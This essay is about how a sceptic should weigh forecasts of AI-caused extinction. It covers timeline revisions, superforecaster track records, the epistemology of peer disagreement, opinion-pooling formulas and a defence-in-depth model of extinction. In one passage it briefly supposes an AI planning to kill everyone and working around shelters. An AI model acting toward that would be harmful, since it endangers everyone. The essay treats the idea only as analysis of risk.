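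By April, coding systems had improved faster than the group expected. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, the group's dates had hardly changed since, and they felt "somewhat more confident" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

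Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the work. The most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would have so large an effect by November. The group now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, even the member who expected it earliest had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also now sees a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

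Moving a forecast date from 2031 to 2028 barely changes the chance that something will exist by 2100. A sceptic like Martin, who already expected the technology, could accept all these revisions and keep his estimate. The revisions matter more to sceptics such as James, who were counting on a slow path to catastrophe, because faster progress gives people less time to respond to each warning.

The revisions are also a reason for caution about confident forecasts in either direction. The AI Futures Project studies this subject full-time, and its dates moved a great deal within one quarter. The new dates may well move again, because the evidence behind the change concerned a single company, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

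### What the misses imply about the risk

Critics of the superforecasters can argue that people who gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 shouldn't be trusted when they put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 0.38%. The two forecasts do share something, since many of the sceptics' reasons for optimism assume gradual change, and AI has repeatedly changed faster than superforecasters expected.

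The size of the correction depends on which part of the forecast was wrong. Someone who holds the superforecasters' medians from the survey after the XPT would put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, and the risk of extinction at 1% if it arrives and about 0.11% if it doesn't. If the news from 2025 and 2026 persuaded them to raise the chance of AGI to 90%, their estimate of extinction would rise fourfold, from 0.225% to about 0.91%. Even certainty that AGI will arrive would raise it only to 1%, and the AI experts in the same survey were at 2%.

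To get further, the critic has to show that the 1% is also too low. The superforecasters may have reached it by imagining that the world would have decades to prepare for AGI. If so, the assumption that led them to underrate AI on the benchmarks would also have led them to underrate the danger, and correcting only the date would not fix the second error. This seems to me the better version of the argument, but the benchmark scores can't confirm it. They show that superforecasters misjudged how fast AI would improve, but they don't test how well people would cope.

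Defenders can reply that predicting test scores and predicting extinction are different skills. FRI found no link between the two. The domain experts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, and in 2023 the concerned group was less accurate than the sceptics on the famous mathematical problems. Both camps expected powerful AI by 2100. A sceptic could have predicted every benchmark correctly and still thought that killing everyone is hard.

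However, the lack of a link isn't strong evidence that the two skills are unrelated. Only a few of the 38 resolved questions were about AI, and there is little reason to expect someone who correctly predicted the price of hydrogen to be right about AI-caused extinction. Comparing the risk estimates of those who were most accurate about AI with everyone else's would be more informative.

I think the misses are good evidence against relying on slow change, but poor evidence for any particular figure. They don't show that the AI experts' 3% is right, because the experts were surprised too. But if superforecasters have tended to underestimate AI, a 90% forecast from them of a lethal AI technology would mean they had been convinced despite that tendency. It would therefore deserve more of a sceptic's attention than the same forecast from a group that usually overestimated AI. This argument is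 weaker if the superforecasters have overcorrected by 2030, as people sometimes do after an embarrassing mistake.

### Are such probabilities any use?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think no estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction is reliable enough to guide government policy. Forecasters can often justify a probability by pointing to similar events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. They think animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

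Scientists can sometimes calculate the risk of an event that nobody has observed. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, for example, and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Nobody has an equally dependable model of how technology and governments will develop.

That leaves forecasters with their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that the XPT's participants still disagreed widely after months of discussion. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so close to zero that it was invisible on FRI's graph. We can't tell who is right from a good forecasting record, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. For example, an excellent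 record on elections would be no reason to believe someone who predicted that aliens would land within a year.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, both because of how people select themselves into the field and because of the logarithmic score, under which the penalty is unlimited for giving zero probability to something that then happens. A forecaster unsure whether a risk is 0.01% or 1% therefore has a reason to report a number near the top of that range.

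Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on the superforecasters over the AI experts if they had to choose, because past research had found that domain experts forecast less accurately. The evidence for that preference is weaker now. FRI scored both groups and found them about equally accurate overall, with the experts ahead on AI, and in Tetlock's 25-year study the proliferation specialists beat the generalists.

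Hickman (2024), who worked on both of FRI's studies and was then at Metaculus, disagreed about policy in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman thinks that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful to governments, alongside scenarios and descriptions in words. Other people can also use the numbers to see who has been right about AI so far. This works for AI's progress, where there are results to check, but it doesn't solve the problem of scoring forecasts of extinction.

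The podcast Doom Debates responded more harshly in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), accusing Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which doesn't require a set of similar past events. This doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who largely accept that people can give probabilities to unique events. They argue that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts what people do, and that a number without a method behind it isn't such a reason.

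Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies to sceptics' low estimates, because if nobody can justify 10%, nobody can justify 0.1% either. Aryeh Englander made a similar point in the comments on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay, asking whether uncertainty isn't a problem for low estimates as well as high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be worth having even if the risk is negligible. Englander agreed, but thought they should also be worth having if the risk is high.

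The small number of people AI has killed so far may not justify a low estimate of extinction risk. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, thinks a projection from those deaths would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but would describe today's AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of existential risk in public policy, but not to making them as an academic exercise or using them in private decisions. A sceptic working out what to believe isn't restricting anyone's freedom and doesn't need to convince an electorate. The sceptic still has to decide how much to worry, even if they can only justify a wide range of estimates.

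They also make an exception for forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects. For these, they accept a good record as evidence of future accuracy, as long as the forecast is about something clear enough to check. The panel's verdict on lethal technology falls between a milestone forecast and an extinction forecast. It concerns what a technology could do, as a milestone forecast does, but nobody can safely test whether a technology could kill everyone, so people in 2100 might still disagree about whether the panel had been right. The superforecasters' record on AI milestones is also poor.

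## When is someone else's forecast a reason to change one's own?

Track records don't show who judges the risk of extinction best, so a sceptic has to decide largely without them how much weight to give other people's opinions. Philosophers have studied the simpler problem of disagreement between two "epistemic peers", people who seem equally good at judging a question.

### The restaurant bill and the horse race

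Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends dividing a restaurant bill. One works out that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. These two have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. Neither is tired or drunk. Christensen thinks the first friend should clearly become less confident in $43, and should probably consider $45 about as likely. He also thinks that if two weather forecasters with the same data and equally good records put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%, each should move towards the other's forecast.

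The equal weight view holds that people should give the opinion of an equally good judge as much weight as their own. Elga (2007) defends it in *Reflection and Disagreement* by considering what would happen if people favoured their own opinions. Suppose that two friends judge a long series of horse races without learning who won, and that whenever they disagree, one of them is 70% confident that she is right. After a hundred disagreements, she will think that she was right in about 70 of them and conclude that she is the better judge. But the disagreements alone give her no evidence about which of them is better.

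Laura, the imaginary sceptic, thinks a lethal technology is 20% likely, while a superforecaster thinks it is 90% likely. If she regards the superforecaster as her peer on that question, she can't prefer her own forecast just because it is hers.

High confidence doesn't exempt a sceptic from revising her forecast either. In another of Christensen's examples, a friend has a ticket in a million-ticket lottery and must add up three numbers on it to find out whether it has won. You add them in your head, get a losing number and remain almost certain that the ticket lost. Then your friend adds them and says she has won. Unless she is joking, your confidence should fall far below a million to one, because she is no more likely than you to have added wrongly. Similarly, a sceptic who puts extinction at one in a million can't dismiss a peer's 1% just because extinction seemed so unlikely beforehand.

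### Judging the judge

Under Christensen's independence principle, people should judge who is more likely to be mistaken without relying on their own reasoning about the question in dispute. A sceptic therefore cannot argue, "The risk is 0.1%, these experts say 3%, so they must be bad at forecasting." But a sceptic may point out that the study of existential risk attracts people who are already worried, because that would be a reason for caution about their forecasts whatever the true risk. Similarly, we can doubt a parent's claim that her child is the best violinist in the school without hearing the child play, because parents tend to overrate their children.

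Some answers are so wild that we can ignore them. If the friend in the restaurant says that each person owes $450, more than the whole bill, Christensen wouldn't take it seriously. He thinks this is consistent with the independence principle, because the friend evidently hasn't checked her answer against the total, and that check is much more reliable than mental arithmetic.

Sceptics could treat the difficulty of killing everyone as a check of this kind, and discount any expert who hadn't thought about survivors on remote islands. It would be harder to claim that the superforecasters had overlooked survivors, because they gave nuclear war a far smaller chance of causing extinction than of killing a tenth of humanity.

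Elga points out that hardly anyone deserves complete deference. He would believe his local forecaster about snow, but if she predicted a rain of eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. The median sceptic in FRI's study has less reason to dismiss a forecast of extinction-capable technology this way, though some people may be inclined to. That sceptic thought the panel had a 20% chance of reaching its verdict, which is far higher than the chance anyone would give a sane meteorologist of forecasting eggplants.

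### Does the original evidence still count?

Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, rejects the equal weight view because it takes no account of who judged the evidence correctly. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 2%, but two peers misread it and arrive at 0.1% and 0.3%. If they settle on 0.2%, they have followed the equal weight view, but their new estimate is still too low by a factor of ten and no better supported than the old ones. According to Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, what someone should believe after a disagreement depends on both the original evidence and other people's opinions of it.

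Kelly's view is hard to follow as advice, because people who have misread the evidence don't know that they have. Laura and the panel will each think they read it correctly. Still, the view gives Laura a reason to go back to the arguments instead of just counting opinions, because any good reasons she has for her 20% still count when 20 superforecasters disagree.

Kelly also thinks the same evidence can make more than one credence reasonable. If one person is at 70% and another slightly lower, perhaps neither has to move. Christensen had already argued against views of this kind in 2007, using the case of two doctors who disagree about a dangerously ill patient. One thinks a certain diagnosis is 65% likely, and the other thinks it is 35% likely. If the diagnosis is right, the best treatment is excruciatingly painful. The first doctor can hardly say that his colleague's opinion is as well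 supported as his own and then order the painful treatment anyway.

Kelly may be right about small differences, but in FRI's study the initial estimates of the median sceptic and the median concerned participant differed by a factor of 250. It is hard to believe that the same evidence supports both estimates equally well.

### When the dispute is wide

Elga thinks the equal weight view doesn't require people to give up their opinions on almost everything controversial, even though there are usually clever and well-informed people on the other side. He gives the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and what part rights play in ethics. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she still thinks Beth is wrong about all these related questions. She therefore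 expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too and doesn't count her as a peer on that subject, and Beth can think the same about Ann.

The dispute about AI looks similar. Sceptics and concerned people also disagree about how quickly technology changes the world, whether an advanced AI would have goals of its own, and how well governments react to warnings, so each side can conclude that the other is unreliable on the whole subject. Elga even thinks that if a friend has been wrong often enough on related questions, her disagreement should make you *more* confident.

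This explains why intelligent people can argue for months without changing their minds, but it gives little assurance about who is right, because two people with opposite errors could each dismiss the other this way indefinitely. A fairer test would set aside the whole cluster of related questions, not just the one in dispute. The two sides would then have to compare things like training, honesty and accuracy on other subjects, and might find that they are closer to being peers than they thought.

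Elga's argument gives a sceptic much less reason to discount the superforecasters' views. They share most of the sceptics' outlook on related questions, and most of the sceptics in the study are superforecasters themselves. Elga notes that people who agree on related questions will usually agree on a new one. If a sceptic's peers nevertheless become convinced that a lethal technology is coming, the sceptic can't explain their conviction by saying that they have always been wrong about this sort of thing.

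### Choosing between experts

None of this shows how to tell who is a peer or a better judge. Elga offers no general answer, because judging a dentist is so different from judging a maths professor. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's 2001 article *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* proposes five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use: the arguments that rival experts give, how many other experts agree with each of them, what qualified people think of their competence, whether they have interests or biases that might mislead them, and how often they have been right before.

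Goldman knew that laypeople often can't follow experts' arguments. But they may be able to see whether one expert keeps answering a rival's objections while the rival merely repeats a claim.

Neither AI experts nor superforecasters clearly do better on these tests. The AI experts have technical training and were less wrong about recent progress in AI. The superforecasters have a longer record on other questions, and fewer of them built their careers around existential risk. If both groups said that a technology capable of causing extinction was very likely, a sceptic would not have to choose between them on that question, though the groups might still disagree about whether anyone would survive it.

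### Turning two opinions into one

Jehle and Fitelson (2009) show in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* that it is hard to define "equal weight" exactly, even though it sounds like an instruction to take the average. The choice of formula matters a great deal for very small probabilities, though it hardly matters for two forecasts of 45% and 55%.

Take a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1%, and AI experts who put it at 3%. These are some of the ways to combine them:

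| Rule | Combined estimate | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.55% | One of the two has misread the evidence, and either is equally likely to be right |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.55% | Both have the same information but interpret it differently |
| Multiplying the odds | 0.003% | Each has separate information, and someone with no information would say 50% |
| Complete deference | 3% | The experts know everything the sceptic knows, and more |

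The last two rows differ by a factor of about a thousand, although the two forecasts are the same.

The plain average of the sceptic's 0.1% and the other estimate of 3% is 1.55%. The larger number dominates, so even if the sceptic's estimate had been one in a billion, the average would still be about 1.5%. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, think averaging can be a fair way to represent a group's opinions but isn't a good way to combine the evidence behind them.

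One problem with averaging forecasts is that the result can depend on whether new evidence arrives before or after the averaging. Suppose the sceptic and the experts both see a result that multiplies the odds of extinction by ten. The sceptic goes from 0.1% to about 1% and the experts go from 3% to 23.6%, which average to 12.3%. If they had averaged their forecasts before seeing the result, they would have gone from 1.55% to 13.6%.

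The geometric mean of the odds avoids this problem. The sceptic's odds are 1 to 999 and the experts' are 3 to 97. Multiplying 1/999 by 3/97 and taking the square root gives odds of about 1 to 180, or a probability of 0.55%. New evidence that everyone shares will have the same effect whether they see it before or after combining their forecasts. Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling for people who have the same information, as they might after a long discussion.

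People with different information can sometimes learn more from each other's forecasts than they would by averaging them. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) borrows an example from Christensen in which two doctors independently check the dose of a drug. One is 97% confident that it is correct and the other is 96% confident. After comparing notes, the first doctor should be more than 97% confident, because a second person has checked the calculation, but an average of the two figures can't exceed 97%.

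Easwaran and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying the odds. For two people with credences *p* and *q*, the combined credence is

*pq* / [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)].

If the sceptic's estimate is 0.1% and the experts' is 3%, this comes to about 0.003%, or one in 32,000. Learning that experts put the risk thirty times higher would make the sceptic lower their own estimate by a factor of about thirty.

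This happens because the simple version of the rule treats 50% as neutral. Anyone below 50% seems to have found evidence against extinction, and an expert who says 3% must have found quite a lot of it. This is an odd reading of an alarmed expert, since few people would start from a 50% chance of extinction before looking at any evidence.

Easwaran and colleagues offer the rule as a shortcut for people who can't do the full calculation with Bayes' rule. They let the neutral point, the forecast that leaves your own unchanged, vary. About 80% of days in Southern California are sunny, so a friend there who gives an 80% chance of sun on Saturday has told you nothing new. To use a different neutral point, you multiply the two odds together and divide by the odds at that point.

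If the sceptic and the experts both started at 1%, for example, the combined estimate is 0.31%, because the experts found evidence that the risk was higher and the sceptic found stronger evidence that it was lower. If they both started at 0.01%, they have both found evidence of danger, and the combined estimate is 24%. If they both started at the sceptic's current estimate of 0.1%, the combined estimate is 3%, because the sceptic is treating the experts as people who started with the same view and then learned more.

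The neutral point therefore matters more than the choice between averaging and multiplying, but the sceptics' and experts' forecasts don't show what it is. To find it, both groups would have to say how likely they thought extinction was before they considered the evidence about AI, and which parts of that evidence they share.

Comparisons on ordinary forecasting questions haven't settled which method of combining forecasts is best. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* favours the geometric mean of odds, which did better than the plain average and the median in two large tests. But *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes that the plain average frequently beats more sophisticated methods. Neither result helps much in deciding how to combine forecasts of 0.1% and 3% for an event that has never happened.

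The plain average is better justified when the forecasts come from incompatible models of the world. If either the sceptic's picture of AI or the experts' is basically right, a sceptic who thinks the two are equally likely should put the risk halfway between 0.1% and 3%. A sceptic who is 90% confident in their own picture should put it at 0.39%. This seems the most natural way to think about the dispute over AI, because the two sides mostly know the same facts. It also makes 0.1% hard to defend as a final answer, since even staying below 0.2% requires the sceptic to be about 97% sure that the experts' picture is wrong.

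### Citing superforecasters only when they agree

Many people who think AI is safe have cited the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of AI-caused extinction. If the same superforecasters later say that a lethal technology is 90% likely, these people would look opportunistic calling the forecasts worthless. Concerned people who dismiss the 0.38% today would look just as opportunistic citing the 90%.

When the XPT results came out, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought it would be hypocritical to refuse to trust experts over his own reasoning when they disagreed with him, because he wishes people who deny the moon landings would do so.

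But the argument allows someone to trust a group more on some subjects than on others. Elga says someone can be your peer in arithmetic but not in ethics. A sceptic could believe that superforecasters understand how governments respond to danger but know too little biology to predict a new weapon. That position would be consistent, as long as the sceptic held it before seeing which forecasts suited their view.

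People can also give more weight to a surprising forecast than to an expected one without being inconsistent. Suppose someone thinks superforecasters are slow to believe in dramatic change, and expects them to say "yes" 40% of the time if the technology is coming and only 2% of the time if it isn't. A "yes" would multiply the odds that it is coming by 20, while a "no" would only reduce them by about 40%. A concerned person with these expectations may largely ignore the superforecasters' current lack of alarm and still take them very seriously if they become alarmed.

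People who use the panel's forecasts to persuade sceptics need to be consistent too. If the panel said that the technology was 90% likely but put extinction at 0.4%, anyone who quoted only the first number would have to explain why the panel was right about the technology but wrong about its consequences.

### How much does agreement add?

Superforecasters and domain experts usually disagree about extreme risks, so it would be striking if both became convinced that a lethal technology was coming. Superforecasters may lack technical knowledge, while experts may tend to see danger in their own field. Because the two groups would have to make the same mistake for different reasons, it's less likely that both are wrong.

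Suppose someone has no idea whether the technology will exist and starts at 50%, then hears a forecast of 90% from each of two groups. If the groups reached their forecasts independently, the multiplicative rule combines their odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1, or 98.8%. If one group copied the other, the answer should be 90%.

The truth would probably be somewhere in between. Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving less weight to people who are partly dependent, so that five people with as much independent information as three would each count as three-fifths of a person. If the two groups were worth one and a half independent groups, the combined figure would be 96.4%.

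Goldman gives an extreme example of why the number of people who agree means little by itself. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. Elga accepts that 99 peers can overrule one person, but only if they assessed the question independently. Superforecasters and AI experts don't all defer to one person, but many of them read the same reports and see the same demonstrations. If the superforecasters raised their forecast because the experts had raised theirs, the second change would add little evidence to the first.

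Discussion can improve each person's judgement, but it also makes their forecasts less independent. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) put superforecasters and experts on the same team, so any later agreement between them would have been partly a result of hearing the same arguments. A sceptic would learn more if FRI asked each group separately, before either had seen the other's forecasts, and also asked what evidence had convinced them.

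Even if the two groups' verdicts were fully independent, the second would add little for someone like Laura. She thinks the technology would have a 0.5% chance of causing extinction if it arrived, so raising her probability that it is coming from 90% to 98.8% raises her estimate of extinction only from 0.45% to 0.49%. The second group would matter more if she only partly trusted the first. Suppose she thinks each group's verdict is three times as likely if the technology is coming as if it isn't. One verdict would raise her probability that it is coming from 20% to 43%, and an independent second one would raise it to 69%.

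### What is left after reading the reasons?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks experts' opinions matter less once we know their reasons. His essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* begins with a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager who each make an unlikely claim about rocks. If neither gives a reason, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But if two people give detailed arguments about physics, one good and one full of gaps, we can judge the arguments and mostly ignore who made them.

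The name comes from probability theory. An argument completely screens off an expert's authority if

*P*(claim | argument and authority) = *P*(claim | argument).

Once you know the argument, learning who believes it doesn't change your estimate. A sceptic who already understood the laboratory result behind the panel's verdict would therefore learn little from the verdict itself.

But knowing the reasons behind a forecast rarely makes the forecast itself worthless as evidence. Both friends can see the restaurant bill and know how to divide it by five, but either can make a mistake, so each one's answer is evidence for the other. A sceptic who has read the panel's report and found it unconvincing should still wonder why 20 accurate forecasters found it convincing. Perhaps they noticed something the sceptic missed, or gave the right weight to a detail the sceptic thought trivial.

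Experts also know things that they can't easily put into an argument. A biologist who has spent years growing viruses may have a good sense of which laboratory steps are hard without being able to explain it to a generalist. Some arguments in biology may also need to stay secret, because a public explanation of exactly how a pathogen could kill everyone would be dangerous. Sceptics might therefore have to judge a panel's verdict without seeing the best evidence for it. The panel's authority would still count as evidence, because sceptics couldn't assess the full argument themselves, but they would also find it harder to check whether the panel had made a mistake.

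### How modest should a forecaster be?

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has worked on biosecurity, argued in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017) that people should defer to others much more than most do. He thinks they should usually adopt the balance of opinion among those who know the subject best, and count their own view as only one among many. If a thousand people are about as well placed to judge as you are, it would be a remarkable coincidence if you were the one who got it right.

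He still wants people to think for themselves. He distinguishes between how likely something seems to a person ("by my lights") and what they believe after allowing for other people's opinions ("all things considered"). Someone could honestly say that extinction looks like a 0.1% risk to them, but that they would use 1% when making a decision.

Yudkowsky attacked this kind of modesty the same year in the book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He thinks we should check whether experts have good incentives before deferring to them. It's very hard to beat the stock market, because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by correcting it. But central bankers don't get rich by choosing the right policy, and outsiders can't profit by correcting them. Yudkowsky says he concluded from economics blogs that the Bank of Japan was making an enormously expensive mistake, and that faster growth after it changed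 course proved him right. The growth is weak evidence, since Japan's economy had also grown in most of the previous ten years.

Still, incentives are a serious problem for deference about extinction, since forecasters can't expect timely rewards or feedback for being right about 2100. Lewis could reply that a lone sceptic deciding whether to defer gets no better rewards or feedback than the panel does, and has fewer people to point out mistakes.

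Alexander, for example, had put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 33%, but thought that the XPT could justify at most 5%. He was drawn to what he calls the outside view, that people should defer to experts even when their own reasoning leads to a different conclusion. He then read an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey described colleagues who thought that AI was mostly hype, or doubted that it could ever understand cause and effect. Alexander found it much easier to defer to experts in the abstract than to people whose arguments he thought were bad.

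Alexander ended up at 20% to 25%. If he had given equal weight to his own 33% and the tournament's 5%, using the geometric mean of the odds, he would have ended up at about 14%. Kelly could defend him if the superforecasters' arguments were bad. Christensen would ask whether Alexander had any reason to distrust the superforecasters other than their disagreement with him about AI. A sceptic who reads the panel's reasoning in 2030 and finds it silly will be in the same position.

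Carlsmith changed his view even less after superforecasters reviewed his report on power-seeking AI and put the risk at 1%, compared with his original 5%. He wrote that their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and that he was unsure how far to trust their forecasts alone on long-term questions. He also said he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was.

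That last reason is a good one if it's true, because someone who has already allowed for expected disagreement shouldn't do so again when it arrives. But it's easy to claim afterwards, and a sceptic could use it to dismiss any verdict from the panel. It would be more convincing if sceptics wrote down two forecasts now, one based only on their own reading of the evidence and one that also allowed for other people's opinions. Without both, we can't tell whether a sceptic's 0.1% already takes those opinions into account or should still change in response to them.

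## If a technology could kill everyone, how likely is it that it would?

Sceptics who trust in human resilience can accept the panel's forecast, because their main doubt is whether the technology would go on to kill everyone.

### Three lines of defence

Disasters happen all the time, but almost none of them could wipe out humanity. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) attribute this to three defences that a disaster would have to get past.

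1. Prevention: people tend to avoid or discourage things that harm them, so most catastrophes never start.
2. Response: when something is plainly doing great harm, people work together to limit it. A catastrophe becomes global only if it hampers their efforts or has too much momentum to stop.
3. Survival: some people spend months cut off from everyone else, or have several years' food in store. A global catastrophe would have to kill them too, or leave the survivors unable ever to recover.

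(Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the last defence "resilience", but sceptics who describe society as resilient usually have all three in mind.)

The probability of extinction is then

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance that the technology causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

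Suppose an existing technology has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, the catastrophe would have a 10% chance of going global, and a global one would have a 2% chance of leaving no survivors. The risk of extinction is then 5% × 10% × 2%, or 0.01%. That is one in 10,000, though none of the three probabilities is extreme. Martin, the imaginary sceptic who expects the technology but trusts humanity to survive it, could get his 0.125% in the same way, from 25% × 5% × 10%.

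The three defences may not work equally well against a given threat. Once a large asteroid hits, for example, people can do little to stop the damage from spreading worldwide, so *g* is close to 100%. People's safety therefore depends on deflecting the asteroid beforehand or having enough food afterwards. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say the greatest risks are those with a realistic chance of getting past every defence.

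### When the defences fail together

The formula is exact only if *g* and *e* are the right conditional probabilities. The 2% has to be the chance of extinction from the kind of catastrophe that prevention and response have already failed to stop. It is easy to use an estimate based on disasters in general instead, which can make the answer far too low.

Suppose the technology has a 90% chance of being fairly ordinary and a 10% chance of being fast and hard to detect, which would weaken all three defences at once.

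| | Causes a catastrophe | Goes global, if it does | Kills everyone, if it goes global | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (90% likely) | 4% | 5% | 1% | 0.002% |
| Fast and hard to detect (10% likely) | 14% | 55% | 11% | 0.85% |
| Weighted average | 5% | 10% | 2% | 0.087% |

Multiplying the averages in the last row gives 0.01%, as before. But the true risk is 0.087%, almost nine times as high, and 98% of it comes from the one-in-ten chance that the technology is the fast kind. If a catastrophe has gone global, there is an 81% chance that the fast kind caused it, so the right value for *e* is about 9%, not 2%.

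One disaster can also weaken the defences against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted extra traffic to this one, and the congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Similarly, two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone.

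Defences can help each other too. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow down research on a treatment, but they might also hinder someone planning an attack. A small disaster could frighten governments into preparing for a large one, as many of the sceptics expect. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave these interactions out of their model, so it can't show whether they raise or lower the risk overall.

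Multiplying small probabilities is most likely to understate the risk of extinction when the threat is an intelligent enemy. A disaster that isn't everywhere, and that people don't carry with them, is extremely unlikely to reach everyone by chance. But a person or an AI trying to kill everyone, unlike an asteroid or a disease, can find out where the shelters are and plan for them. If that planning raised both *g* and *e* to 50%, the original 5% chance of a catastrophe would mean a 1.25% chance of extinction, 125 times the first estimate.

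The panel's verdict also affects *e*. Under the strict standard, an extinction-capable technology *could* reach people on remote islands, so a sceptic can't justify the 2% just by pointing out that people live there. The sceptic can still argue that nobody would use the technology to its full extent, or that it would go wrong in some limited way. But if *e* were 50%, 5% × 10% × 50% would be 0.25%, and a sceptic who wanted a much lower figure would have to rely on prevention and response.

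### The evidence that people would survive

Humans are very hard to wipe out. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, says a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. It would also have to overcome people's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it. A deadly disease, for example, would have to reach submarine crews and isolated peoples. Nick Beckstead, a researcher whom Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite, argued that building more disaster shelters would add little because such people already serve much the same purpose.

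Disasters near this scale are also rare. According to Astral Codex Ten, it is unclear whether any event in recorded history killed a tenth of humanity within five years, the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. Societies have recovered from enormous losses, too. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but the population eventually grew far beyond its old level.

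People survived much worse disasters before they had modern technology. The most severe volcanic eruption of the past two million years was at Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it nearly drove humans extinct, but this is controversial, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this long survival into numbers. If the risk of extinction from natural causes were very high, humans would probably have died out long ago. With a constant yearly risk μ, the chance of lasting *t* years is

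*e*^(−μ*t*),

where *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not the *e* of the previous formula. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of one in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long is about one in a million, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 the chance is about 10%, which makes that a less certain limit. The genus *Homo*, which includes our extinct relatives, goes back about two million years and gives a tighter one.

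| Evidence | Confidence | Natural risk is below, per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | Near certainty | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | Modest | 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% |
| The genus *Homo*, two million years | Modest | 1 in 870,000 | 0.011% |

These are upper limits, so the true risk could be far smaller. The method covers every natural cause, including those nobody has thought of, so it doesn't need a list of dangers.

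Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because people made them. At the peak in 1986 there were 70,000 warheads, more than enough to devastate civilisation. Two hostile superpowers owned most of them but never fought a nuclear war. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. People also reduced the danger. By the mid-1960s both sides could hide missiles in submarines, so neither could destroy the other's whole arsenal in a surprise attack, and each had less reason to strike first. A sceptic can fairly say that this is how people behave when they know a technology might kill them.

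### How much the past can show

The limits on natural risk apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say the limits don't cover nuclear weapons, biological weapons or climate change. They think human-made dangers are probably greater than natural ones.

They illustrate this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, even the lower of Kennedy's odds would put the risk of extinction that year at about one in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious limit on natural risk. Kennedy's odds and the one in a thousand are both guesses, but the example shows that a single crisis could carry as much risk as almost 300 years of natural dangers at the tightest limit in the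 table, even if nuclear war would rarely kill everybody.

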